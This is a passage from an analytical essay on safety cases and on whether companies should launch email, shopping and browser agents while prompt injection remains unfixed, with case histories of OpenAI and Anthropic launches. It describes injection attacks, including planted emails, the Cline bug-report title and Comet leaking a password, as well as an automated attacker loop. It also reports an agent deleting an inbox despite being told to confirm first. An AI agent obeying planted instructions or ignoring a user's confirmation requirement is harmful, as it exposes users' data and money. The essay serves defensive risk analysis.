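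Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the criticisms but find the worry about confirmation bias credible. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective or worth their cost. That leaves little evidence for choosing between the two systems.

A fixed process is harder to rely on for prompt injection than for aircraft parts, because attackers can study the required tests and design attacks that the tests miss. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had passed tests against fixed lists of attacks. A fixed process could still require sound basic safeguards, such as spending limits in ordinary code, but someone would have to judge whether those were enough for a particular agent.

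A company could also repeat the "safe anyway" mistake. Leveson said in testimony, published by the MIT Energy Initiative as *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, that after a period without accidents people commonly assume risk is falling and change their behaviour. A browser agent may go a year without a known theft because its defences are good, or because criminals have not yet found it worth attacking. If the product team then asks for a higher spending limit, the increase would give criminals a reason to attack.

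### How confident can anyone be in a long argument?

Even an honest author may struggle to state how much confidence a safety case deserves. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a weather forecast. A forecaster who predicts sun may also know that such forecasts are wrong one time in 20. Similarly, a company can estimate that 1% of attacks succeed and have separate doubts about the reasoning behind the estimate.

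Together, these doubts lower confidence in the whole case. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a cybersecurity case with seven components, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component. If the shopping company is 95% confident in each of its four claims, and the claims are independent, it should be only about 81% confident that all four are true.

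A safety case is less fragile when its conclusion still holds if one claim proves false. The spending limit in the shopping example works even if the red team missed an attack. A company can therefore gain more confidence by adding an independent limit than by running the same attack test again.

The percentages may mean little. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these techniques usually offer an example with a plausible answer, but don't test the technique in an experiment or against past cases. Barrett and colleagues also found the numbers hard to justify, but think that estimating them improves the safety case.

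Evidence can also go out of date quickly. An argument that relied on Claude Opus 5's low attack success rate in coding tests would have failed once Gray Swan retrained its automated attacker, even though the model had not changed.

### Named doubts, outside reviewers and expiry dates

Safety engineers have responded to these criticisms by building disagreement into the method. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in the case might be false or unsupported. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a drone that can safely fly in the current wind, unless there is unexpected turbulence higher up. They propose a standard record for each defeater. For the shopping agent, one might read:

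- **What:** an advertising network could deliver a new attack to many agents on the same day.
- **Who and when:** an outside tester raised it before launch.
- **Where:** it applies to any page that carries advertisements.
- **Why it matters:** the estimate of 5,000 hijacks assumes that attacks arrive gradually.
- **How the company responded:** it added the 24-hour wait and an alarm for sudden rises in similar orders.
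- **Remaining risk:** an attack that places varied orders might not set off the alarm.
- **When to look again:** after any rise in the card limit or any attack through an advertisement.

Gohar and colleagues derived the format from 46 papers and have tried it in only two case studies. They warn that companies can game this kind of analysis when it is not transparent. For instance, a company could record 20 trivial doubts, resolve them all and leave out the serious one.

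Reviewers who want to find fault make that harder. Barrett and colleagues compare people who write safety cases to defence lawyers, whose bias does little harm if a prosecutor argues the other side. They recommend three rounds of challenge, by the writers, by colleagues outside the team and by independent experts. They cite an outside review that uncovered a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. This fits with Haddon-Cave's complaint that outsiders had written the Nimrod case, because the people who run a system can write the case and still have outsiders challenge it.

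Hawkins wants the safety case challenged at every stage of its writing, before the design is final. Some challenges show that a claim is false. For example, a working attack would disprove a company's claim that none existed. Others show only that the evidence does not support the claim. If the red team never tried hiding instructions in images, its low success rate is not evidence that the agent resists such attacks, although it might.

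An expiry date limits how long a safety case can rely on ageing evidence. The shopping company's claim lasts 90 days, but the company could end it early if it changes the model, adds a tool or discovers a new kind of attack. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps its red team working after launch and buys jailbreaks on black markets, as a criminal might. An expiry date only constrains the company if something happens when it passes, so the shopping agent should then stop making purchases until someone renews the case.

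Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed too little of the original method. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and passing a test flight is only part of the evidence. In the shopping example, too, the design decision to cap payments supports the safety case more than the 1,000 test attacks do.

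### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has moved towards this style of reasoning. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety once their models pass certain thresholds. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That will probably require evidence that jailbreaks cannot reliably get past the safeguards for long. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously, but says it cannot give guarantees against "continually adaptive attackers".

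Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about Anthropic's models and the safeguards, then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose notable departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. These reports contain much of what a safety case needs, and the schedule limits how old the argument can get.

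The policy does not define what makes an argument strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the decision depends heavily on the risk that competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report.

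Outside review is compulsory only in some circumstances, such as when a report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and leaves out information that a reader would need to assess the risk. The Trust can also demand a review and approve the reviewers, powers that Anthropic added in April 2026. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a policy built on flexibility and strong arguments, which Anthropic can change at any time, ultimately depends on trust. He was writing about the version published in February, before the Trust had these powers. The April changes make it harder for Anthropic to choose a friendly reviewer, but a critical review would not by itself stop a launch.

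Risk Reports cover only catastrophic risks, so a hijacked shopping agent falls outside them.

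## Should a company wait for a fix before it launches?

Company frameworks set no conditions for launching an ordinary shopping or email agent, so the company that builds one must decide whether to wait for a fix or launch with mitigations. Those who favor waiting and those who favor launching mostly accept that prompt injection has no fix yet, but they disagree about whether a company can correct its mistakes after launch.

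### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting combines points from several critics:

1. Much of the harm falls on people who cannot judge the risk or did not choose it.
2. A company cannot easily withdraw a product once others depend on it.
3. A period without attacks is weak evidence of safety, and it tends to lower a company's standards.
4. So the company cannot count on correcting its mistakes later, and should wait for a fix.

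The conclusion follows only if mitigations cannot keep the harm small in the meantime, which depends on the capability.

### People who did not choose the risk

Users often have little basis for judging the risk. In Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger complains that more and more vendors trust whatever a model produces or "offload responsibility to users". OpenAI, for example, advises users to give an agent only the data it needs for a task and to check the details before they confirm an action. To follow that advice, users need some idea of what could go wrong. Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI's launch announcement for its Atlas browser mostly left those risks to a July document about an earlier product. Most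 of Atlas's users know far less about prompt injection than he does.

Some people affected by a flaw never chose the product. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose makers used a Claude agent to sort incoming bug reports. In January 2026 an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several other flaws to get malicious code into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent.

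Instagram account owners also had no say when Meta let an AI support agent change the email address on an account. According to The Executive Brief's *Meta's AI support agent let attackers steal Instagram accounts*, attackers used a VPN to appear to be in the owner's area, then asked the agent to make the change.

The usual reply, that users share responsibility for the risk, is reasonable for someone who sets an agent's limits and enjoys its benefits, but it does not apply to an Instagram user whose account a stranger took through Meta's own support system. The Frontier Model Forum argues for shared responsibility on behalf of the AI industry in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which asks developers, deployers and users each to make deliberate choices about how much authority an agent has.

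The Instagram thefts are a poor reason to wait for a fix to prompt injection, because Meta could have stopped them with an ordinary identity check that the agent could not skip. NextGenGadgetsAI (2026), a technology blog, also concludes that the check has to run outside the model.

### Products that others depend on

David C supports the claim about withdrawal with the history of SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites but few had dealt with the risk. David C fears that companies are repeating the pattern by building generative AI into most applications before designing for prompt injection.

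A company that runs its agent on its own servers can reply that it is better placed than the owners of those websites. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that the company found a new class of attack, trained its browser agent to resist it and gave every Atlas user the new version. OpenAI could presumably switch off a feature just as quickly. Nobody can do that for OpenClaw, because people download it and run it on their own computers.

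Switching off a feature may still be commercially difficult. Suppose a travel agency has closed its booking desk and lets an email agent handle all its bookings. If the agent's maker suspends sending for a week, the agency may lose more than the attacks would have cost it, so it will press the maker not to do so. The maker can reduce this pressure by warning customers in the contract that it may suspend the feature without notice, so that the agency keeps some staff who can take bookings. The claim about withdrawal is therefore strong for software that a company gives away for others to run, but for a hosted service it depends on what the company arranged with its customers before launch.

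### Quiet periods and the normalization of deviance

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger borrows a concept from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA had seen damage to the rubber seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights, but each shuttle had come back safely, so managers gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On Challenger's last flight, a seal failed and seven people died.

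Rehberger thinks AI companies are drifting in the same way, and describes two ways this can cause harm. A company may come to trust a model that makes mistakes even when no one is attacking it, such as wiping a production database. That trust also makes attacks easier, because people have stopped checking what the agent does.

The first kind of harm can happen without an attacker. Krebs on Security reports that Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

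Willison (2025) discussed Rehberger's essay in December, seven weeks before the attack on Cline began, and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until a headline-grabbing attack caused real economic harm.

A quiet year proves little if attackers have had no reason to try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks its agent is equally likely to be secure or insecure. Few criminals are interested yet, so an insecure agent would have a 20% chance of a serious incident in its first year, and a secure one a 2% chance. If the year passes without an incident, the probability that the agent is insecure becomes

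(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 45%

The company has learned almost nothing from a year without an incident. If criminals had been trying hard enough to give an insecure agent a 90% chance of an incident, the same year would have cut the probability that the agent was insecure to about 9%.

A company can find out whether anyone has been trying to attack its system by logging failed tool calls. David C recommends this because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. A year with thousands of failed attacks and no successes is much better evidence that the system can resist attacks than a year with no attacks.

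Waiting for a fix does not prevent the drift that Rehberger describes, because it can begin whenever the product launches, even if engineers have fixed this particular flaw. A company can guard against the drift by deciding before launch what evidence would justify raising a limit, and by not accepting an absence of incidents alone as enough.

### The case for launching with mitigations

OpenAI and others argue for launching on different grounds:

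1. No technology is free of flaws, and people fall for phishing too.
2. Real use reveals attacks that tests miss.
3. Delay costs users real benefits.
4. Users who cannot get a guarded product may turn to a less guarded one.
5. Rigid rules encourage companies to satisfy the letter of a rule and put their effort in the wrong place.
6. So the company should launch with mitigations and keep improving them.

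Like the case for waiting, the case for launching is incomplete. Its premises could justify launching some version of a product without justifying the version the company wants to sell.

### The comparison with phishing

OpenAI writes in its post on Atlas that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", will probably never be fully solved. It wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would trust a competent colleague who knows about security. Employers already accept a similar risk when they hire people, some of whom will click on bad links.

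Employees click on phishing emails fairly often. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed a company that sent its employees simulated phishing emails for a year and gave immediate feedback to those who fell for them. The failure rate dropped from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August and averaged 4.2% in the last quarter, but at least 35.5% of employees fell for an email at least once during the year. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during onboarding phases but accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

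Claude Opus 4.8 had a 0.5% attack success rate in the browser with its safeguards on, but the tests differ too much to show whether it is safer than these employees. The employees received simulated phishing emails, whereas the agent faced injections that professionals had designed for an earlier model. Other attackers have beaten newer agents far more often.

The Decoder objects to OpenAI's comparison between attacks on its agent and scams on people, because people can learn to spot scams, whereas only OpenAI can find a technical fix for its agent. The site thinks the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or implies that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do. The Decoder draws too sharp a contrast between people and agents, since OpenAI also trains its agents against new attacks. Training lowers the failure rate for both but does not eliminate failures.

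An agent can fall for prompt injection, which plants instructions in what it reads, and for social engineering, the psychological tricks that con artists use on people. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) argues that web agents inherit people's blind spots and often lack their scepticism. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested agents against social engineering, both alone and combined with prompt injection. Adding the injections affected some models far more than others, which suggests that a model can resist one kind of attack and remain weak against the other.

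Agents also have fewer ways than employees to check a suspicious story. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents received an urgent email that appealed to authority and asked them to distrust their usual contacts. Both refused at once, as a well-trained employee would, but neither seriously considered that the email might be genuine. They could check a sender's identity only through the same platforms that an attacker might have compromised, whereas an employee could telephone someone.

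Finally, copies of an agent tend to fail on the same inputs, whereas an email that fools one employee may not fool the next.

Comparing AI agents to employees defeats the demand for a flawless product, because nobody could employ people by that standard either. But most critics have a narrower objection, to one known flaw that outsiders can exploit. Employers do not simply trust their staff to spot every scam. A finance department may require a second person to approve a large payment because the first might be fooled. If agents are like employees, they need similar limits.

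### Attacks that tests miss

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that assessing models both before and after deployment helps the company better understand hazards as they emerge in the real world. The company also watches for attacks on its users so that it can copy the techniques and train against them.

The launch of the Atlas browser gives some support for this. After it launched in October 2025, several outside researchers showed that a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link could manipulate its agent (Fortune, December 2025). They needed access to the browser to do this.

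However, OpenAI's best example of discovering new attacks did not come from customers. The company trained an automated attacker that works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker proposes an injection, such as an email for the user's inbox.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent to see how it would respond.
3. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders.
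4. It revises the injection and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version.

The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one simulated case, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

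OpenAI could have run this search before launch. It could also have given outside researchers early access with fake accounts and fake money. A general release is better for learning how often users encounter hostile content and what they ask an agent to do, but it is a harmful way to learn that an agent will forward tax documents to a stranger, because a real user's documents have to be exposed first.

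### What delay costs

In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, Altman makes the case for the benefits of OpenAI's agents, which launched in September 2026 and can schedule meetings, arrange travel and draw up budgets. He called them "an AI helper that always has your back". Meta (2026) says its own agent, Muse, can negotiate on a person's behalf, sell a car for more or lower a bill.

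These are sellers' descriptions, but some critics want the same help. Security expert Hed Kovetz says in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love to have an agent handle his email, orders and bills. But he does not trust any commercial agent with that access, because he thinks the leading companies rushed them to market without enough security. An early launch does not benefit someone like him until the security improves.

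For everyone else, the harm from a delay depends on what the company offers in the meantime. Suppose an email agent would save a user 50 minutes a week if it sent messages by itself, and 40 minutes if it drafted them for the user to approve. The user misses out on ten minutes a week if the company launches only the drafting version, and 50 if it launches nothing. The premise is therefore a strong objection to withholding a whole product, but a much weaker one to withholding only its riskiest feature. On the figures invented earlier for a browser agent, the benefits could far exceed the losses, but rare severe cases could also cancel out those benefits.

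### Will users turn to something less safe?

The use of OpenClaw shows that many people will use a powerful agent with few protections. Krebs on Security reports that people adopted it rapidly after its release in November 2025 and that it is most useful with access to someone's entire digital life. James Wilson, a technology editor quoted in the article, thinks far too many users install it on personal devices without isolating it first.

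Some of these users have left their agents exposed to the internet. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages where a stranger could read private messages and collect the passwords and keys that the agent used. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, concluded that such exposure can let an attacker take over the agent completely. A company could reasonably argue that these users would be safer with a product that has safeguards.

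But guarded agents were already available when people took up OpenClaw, so its success does not show that a lack of them drove people to it. Atlas had launched the month before, and Krebs on Security notes that more established assistants such as Claude and Copilot could do many of the same things. People apparently chose OpenClaw because it would do more on its own initiative. If so, launching a guarded agent may not win them back. The same reasoning would also count against every mitigation that annoys users, since each extra approval might send a few more of them to OpenClaw.

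The people who switch may also be unusual, since agents of this kind were popular mainly with developers and IT workers. Meta says it built Muse for billions of people and that using it requires no technical experience. If Meta had held Muse back, most of those people would probably have used no agent at all.

Waiting for a fix can do more harm than good if enough users switch to a less safe product. Suppose a guarded agent causes $2 of harm per user each year and an unguarded one causes $20. Withholding the guarded agent increases total harm only if more than one in ten of its would-be users turn to the unguarded one. If 3% do, total harm falls by 70%. In general, the break-even share is the guarded agent's harm per user divided by the unguarded agent's. The argument for launching to keep users from switching therefore gets stronger as the guarded product gets safer, and a company with weak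 mitigations can hardly rely on it.

This calculation leaves out the benefits of both products. Nobody can fill in the real numbers from the reports about OpenClaw, which don't show how many people switched because a company had delayed or restricted something. O'Reilly claims more broadly that the economics of agents make their adoption inevitable, whatever the security risks. Even if that is true, a company can still choose which features to offer first.

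### Rigid rules

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky objects to binding promises in general. He thinks companies should seek the greatest reduction in risk for a given amount of "business pain". He argues that a rigid rule can take safety staff away from more important work and cause a backlash against safety measures generally. He adds that people who have to implement a rule they find unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

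Karnofsky's example of misdirected effort comes from the security half of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for which the company worked hard to limit how much data could leave its network. He considers this a reasonable choice, but worries that such priorities led the company to neglect many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

The same thing could happen with prompt injection. If a rule requires that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a company has an incentive to test with weak attacks. Requiring users to approve every action leads them to click "yes" without reading. Meta executives acknowledged this second danger when they launched Muse, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

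Karnofsky still sees value in rules, and he credits Anthropic's policy with much of the company's progress on jailbreaks. He thinks the danger is greatest when the people writing a rule are unsure what a good commitment would look like. That uncertainty was a serious problem for rules about future models with unknown abilities. It is less serious for an agent that reads strangers' emails, because engineers already know several limits that would help, such as preventing the agent from writing to new recipients after it reads a stranger's email. A rule requiring that limit is hard to satisfy only on paper, since anyone can test whether the agent can still write to a new recipient.

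Karnofsky also admits that the flexibility to do the right thing lets a company do nothing instead. His argument therefore favours rules that set specific, testable limits over vague demands for security or impossible demands for a fix, and it gives little support to a company that wants no rules at all.

### When mistakes can be corrected

The cases for waiting and for launching both depend on the capability. The arguments about learning from real use and about the harm of delay are strongest when mistakes can be reversed. If an agent books the wrong hotel room and the hotel allows free cancellation, the user loses a few minutes and the company learns something. If an agent leaks a medical letter, no later update can undo the disclosure. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, on an earlier browser agent, lists mistakes that are hard to reverse among the product's risks. In response, OpenAI made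 the agent refuse some high-risk tasks and ask for confirmation before critical actions.

Consent to the risk also matters. If a user understands the risk and decides that the saved time is worth it, a company that refuses to sell the product overrides that user's choice about their own affairs. However, the user cannot consent for a friend whose messages are in the inbox, although compensation might partly address the friend's complaint.

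The decision also depends on how many people one attack can reach. The comparison with phishing works reasonably well for isolated failures, which a company can investigate and learn from one at a time. In a mass failure, most of the damage may have happened by the time the company gets its first warning. Being able to switch off a hosted agent helps only if the company reacts faster than the harm unfolds.

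| Capability | Can the company undo the harm? | Who suffers it? | Can one attack reach many users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a public page, with no access to accounts | Mostly, by correcting the summary | The reader | Yes, but most losses are small |
| Sending email | Rarely | The user, recipients and people whose messages leak | Yes, and messages can spread the attack |
| Moving money | Up to an amount it can refund | Mostly the user | Yes, unless payments wait |

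### Summarising a public page

Asking an agent to summarise a web page can compromise an account, even though it looks like the safest thing an agent can do. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* describes a test in which researchers asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarise a page on the discussion site Reddit. Text on the page led Comet to create a temporary password for a made-up victim's Perplexity account and send the password to the attacker.

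The user had asked only for a summary, but Comet could do much more. A company judging the risk therefore has to consider everything the agent can do while it reads the page. When Atlas launched, Fortune (2025) described its "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's account credentials. If a summariser also has no access to private files or conversations, and no tool for sending anything, a planted instruction can do little except distort the summary.

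A distorted summary can still do harm, for instance by giving a false phone number for a bank. But the page's owner could already have put the false number on the page, and the reader can open the page to check. A company has little reason to delay this version until someone fixes prompt injection. It should hold back the version that reads the page while logged in to all the user's accounts.

### Sending email

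Email has most of the features that favour waiting. A sent message is hard to recall, may expose people who never used the agent, and can carry the attack into other inboxes. OpenAI warns Atlas users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. Many people would want an email agent for roughly that kind of task. Atlas is also designed to ask for confirmation before it sends an email, but this helps only if the user reads the confirmation request carefully.

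Muse and OpenAI's dots add further controls. Muse asks before it sends an email, and users can let it read their mail without letting it send any. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts.

Given the arguments above, a company may launch an agent that reads mail and drafts replies, as long as the user approves the exact text and recipient and the agent has no other way to send data out. The company may also let the agent send a few fixed kinds of message without approval, such as accepting or declining a meeting with no added text. It should wait for a fix before letting the agent send anything to anyone after reading a stranger's email. The user's convenience cannot outweigh a leak of other people's emails, and no current mitigation can undo such a leak.

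### Moving money

Harm from payments is often easier to repair than harm from email, though payments seem more dangerous. A company can cap the amount, delay the transfer and refund the loss. Payment firms are already preparing for agents that pay on users' behalf. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* cites two services that aim to allow this, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay.

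*ScamWorld* (2026) tested web agents on fraudulent websites and found that they went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, compared with 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet. When a site told them to pay a private individual, they did so 22% of the time. These rates come from scam sites, so they do not show how often an agent would lose money in ordinary shopping.

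The agents' own warnings offered limited protection. In 220 of the 492 cases where a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk on the site before taking the final step. While booking a rental, for example, one agent questioned a deposit to a private owner through Zelle, an American service for sending money between bank accounts, and then went ahead. A safeguard that asks an agent about risks would also need to stop the payment when the agent reports one.

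These results should affect which mitigations companies choose. When Muse pays through the payment service Link, a one-time card hides the user's real card details. This protects against theft of those details, which agents in *ScamWorld* rarely gave away, but it does not stop a deceived agent from paying a fraudulent shop. The purchase protections that Meta lists cover lost or damaged items, price drops and returns, but it is unclear whether they also cover payments to a fake seller.

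Most of these scams would still work if prompt injection were fixed. A scammer with a fake shop does not need to plant an instruction if the agent believes that the shop is real. Waiting for a fix before letting the agent move money would therefore delay the product without removing much of this risk, and the company would still need the spending limits afterwards.

A company could launch small card purchases now if it caps them, delays unusual ones and promises to refund fraud. Large transfers to new recipients should wait until a person confirms the recipient through a channel the agent does not control. The Decoder goes further and argues that using agents for banking at all is hard to justify until someone fixes the underlying flaw. That is persuasive for an agent with free use of a savings account, but less so for one that can only pay the customer's existing electricity supplier.

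### Does narrowing the capability settle the dispute?

When an agent only writes summaries, removing its access to accounts nearly settles the disagreement over whether to wait for a fix. Users lose little, and the change takes away most of what an attacker could gain, so people on both sides can accept the launch.

A cautious company would remove some of an agent's features for handling email and money, but those are the ones many customers want most. If the company restricts the agent, people can still disagree about what it should be allowed to do and who may change those limits. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that agent security involves trade-offs with usability and friction for users. A company that loses customers to that friction has a reason to keep expanding what its agent may do.

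In Muse, a separate agent called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. To avoid tiring people with requests, Meta lets previously authorised, lower-risk tasks proceed without a new approval. A permission can cover a single task, a service, a transaction or a period of time. This is a sensible response to users approving requests carelessly, but it also makes their protection depend on how well Sentinel judges risk and whether an attacker can fool it too.

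Risk can also build up as a user adds permissions. A user might let an agent read all incoming mail in March, search old messages in April and answer customers without approval in May. Each step saves time and looks modest, but the agent now has the lethal trifecta, a combination that a cautious company would have refused to launch. A deployment condition that applies only on launch day would miss this, so the company needs to check the whole set of permissions each time a user adds one.

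## Have companies held products back over flaws they could not fix?

Companies have delayed or withdrawn AI products over known flaws several times since 2015, but they rarely waited until the flaw was gone. They ended most holds by adding mitigations, removing the most dangerous feature or limiting who could use the product. OpenAI's agents are the case most similar to an email or shopping agent, because the flaw was prompt injection.

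### OpenAI's first agent

In October 2024 Anthropic let developers try a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and Microsoft had also released agents. OpenAI had started work on agents early but had not launched any. Landymore relays a January 2025 report by The Information that OpenAI was holding back because of prompt injection (*There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*). Some OpenAI staff were surprised by what they saw as Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, because Anthropic had acknowledged the danger but mainly just advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

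OpenAI published no condition for the launch, so outsiders could not know what would count as ready. Prompt injection may not have been the only cause of the delay, since a company might also hold back an agent that makes mistakes when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI gave the unprotected agent, later named Operator, 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, and the agent made 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

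Operator launched on 23 January 2025, about two weeks after the report, with the flaw still in place. OpenAI had tested it on 31 injection scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. The agent fell for 62% of them with no mitigations, 47% with added instructions alone and 23% in its final form. OpenAI's reviewers considered only one of the remaining failures truly concerning, and a separate monitor caught it. The monitor paused the agent when it detected a possible injection on the screen.

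The monitor missed one of 77 attacks collected from red-team sessions and raised a false alarm on about one ordinary screen in 300. Both tests used attacks that OpenAI already knew about, so the results are weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch new ones. But after red-teamers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day.

OpenAI also limited what Operator could do. It trained the agent to refuse banking transactions and to ask before sending an email or buying something. In tests, the agent asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. On email sites, it stopped working if the user left the page. OpenAI first gave access to only a small group of users and said it would study their experience before a broader release.

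### From Operator to dots

Over the next 20 months, OpenAI described the flaw more frankly while giving its agents more access. In March 2025 it opened the model behind Operator to selected developers and warned that prompt injection could do more harm because the agent might run directly on a developer's computer. It recommended running the agent in an isolated environment and supervising it closely.

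ChatGPT agent, which followed in July, reached more users and could type commands into a terminal. OpenAI activated the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework requires for models with High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed that threshold. The framework had a threshold for biology, which prompted this precaution, but none for prompt injection.

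In October OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with an agent that works with the user's own data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, then called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post that Willison quoted the day after the launch. In December, when Atlas had been available for two months, OpenAI wrote that the problem would probably never be fully solved. The company added that the nature of the flaw makes firm guarantees difficult, but it did not name an attack success rate at which it would withdraw the agent.

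Some security researchers thought OpenAI had launched too early. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who doubted that the trade-off made sense for everyday users. He first wanted much clearer boundaries on what such systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI could have adopted a version of this as a launch condition, because it doesn't require a fix for the flaw. OpenAI itself describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, it worked half the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

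In June 2026 OpenAI added an optional Lockdown Mode with extra protection against prompt injections. *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes it as a feature for the small set of users who might need it. Users who did not turn it on kept the ordinary safeguards.

OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents, in late September. Each dot has its own computer and works across whichever apps the user connects. OpenAI's safety post for the launch lists a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, the custom rules and the separate check before each action. These are all mitigations, and dots were still vulnerable to prompt injection at launch. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had reportedly kept an agent off the market because of that flaw.

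OpenAI probably lost little by launching its first agent later than Anthropic. According to The Information, ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying weekly users, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users, and fell below one million within months. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion. A person who knew about the project said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. A longer delay might also have done little harm, but OpenAI could not have known that at the start of 2025, when Altman expected agents to join the workforce that year.

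### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic was more cautious with its browser agent than it had been in 2024. In August 2025 it gave the agent, a browser extension called Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. Anthropic reported that 23.6% of test attacks succeeded without the new mitigations and 11.2% with them. It blocked the agent from some kinds of sites, including financial services, and said it wanted to get these rates much closer to zero before releasing the extension more widely.

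In November Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. It opened its browser extension to all Max subscribers that month and to its other paying customers in December. It also wrote that 1% was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune to such attacks.

This public condition tied a wider release to the attack success rate and kept the extension in a small pilot for about three months. But Anthropic had not specified a number, so it could decide for itself when the rate was close enough to zero. The August and November tests also differed, so their rates of 11.2% and 1% are not directly comparable. OpenAI had launched Atlas in the meantime. Anthropic may have felt pressure to follow, or it may have been waiting for the more resistant model, and the dates fit both explanations.

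### A model that nobody could recall

OpenAI faced a different unfixable flaw in 2025, when it planned to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. In July, Altman postponed the release indefinitely to run more safety tests. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a rival model, Kimi K2, hours earlier.

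OpenAI released its model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, less than four weeks later, without having found a way to make safeguards permanent. As Wallace and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach its High threshold. OpenAI assumed that the safeguards would fail and measured what an attacker could then do. David C recommends the same approach to prompt injection. A company can pass such a test without fixing the flaw if the capability is limited enough.

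### Claude Mythos Preview

In the best-known cases of 2026, companies held back new models because of their hacking skills. Both criminals and people who defend software want a model that can find and exploit security flaws, and no developer can guarantee that a jailbreak won't get past the model's refusals.

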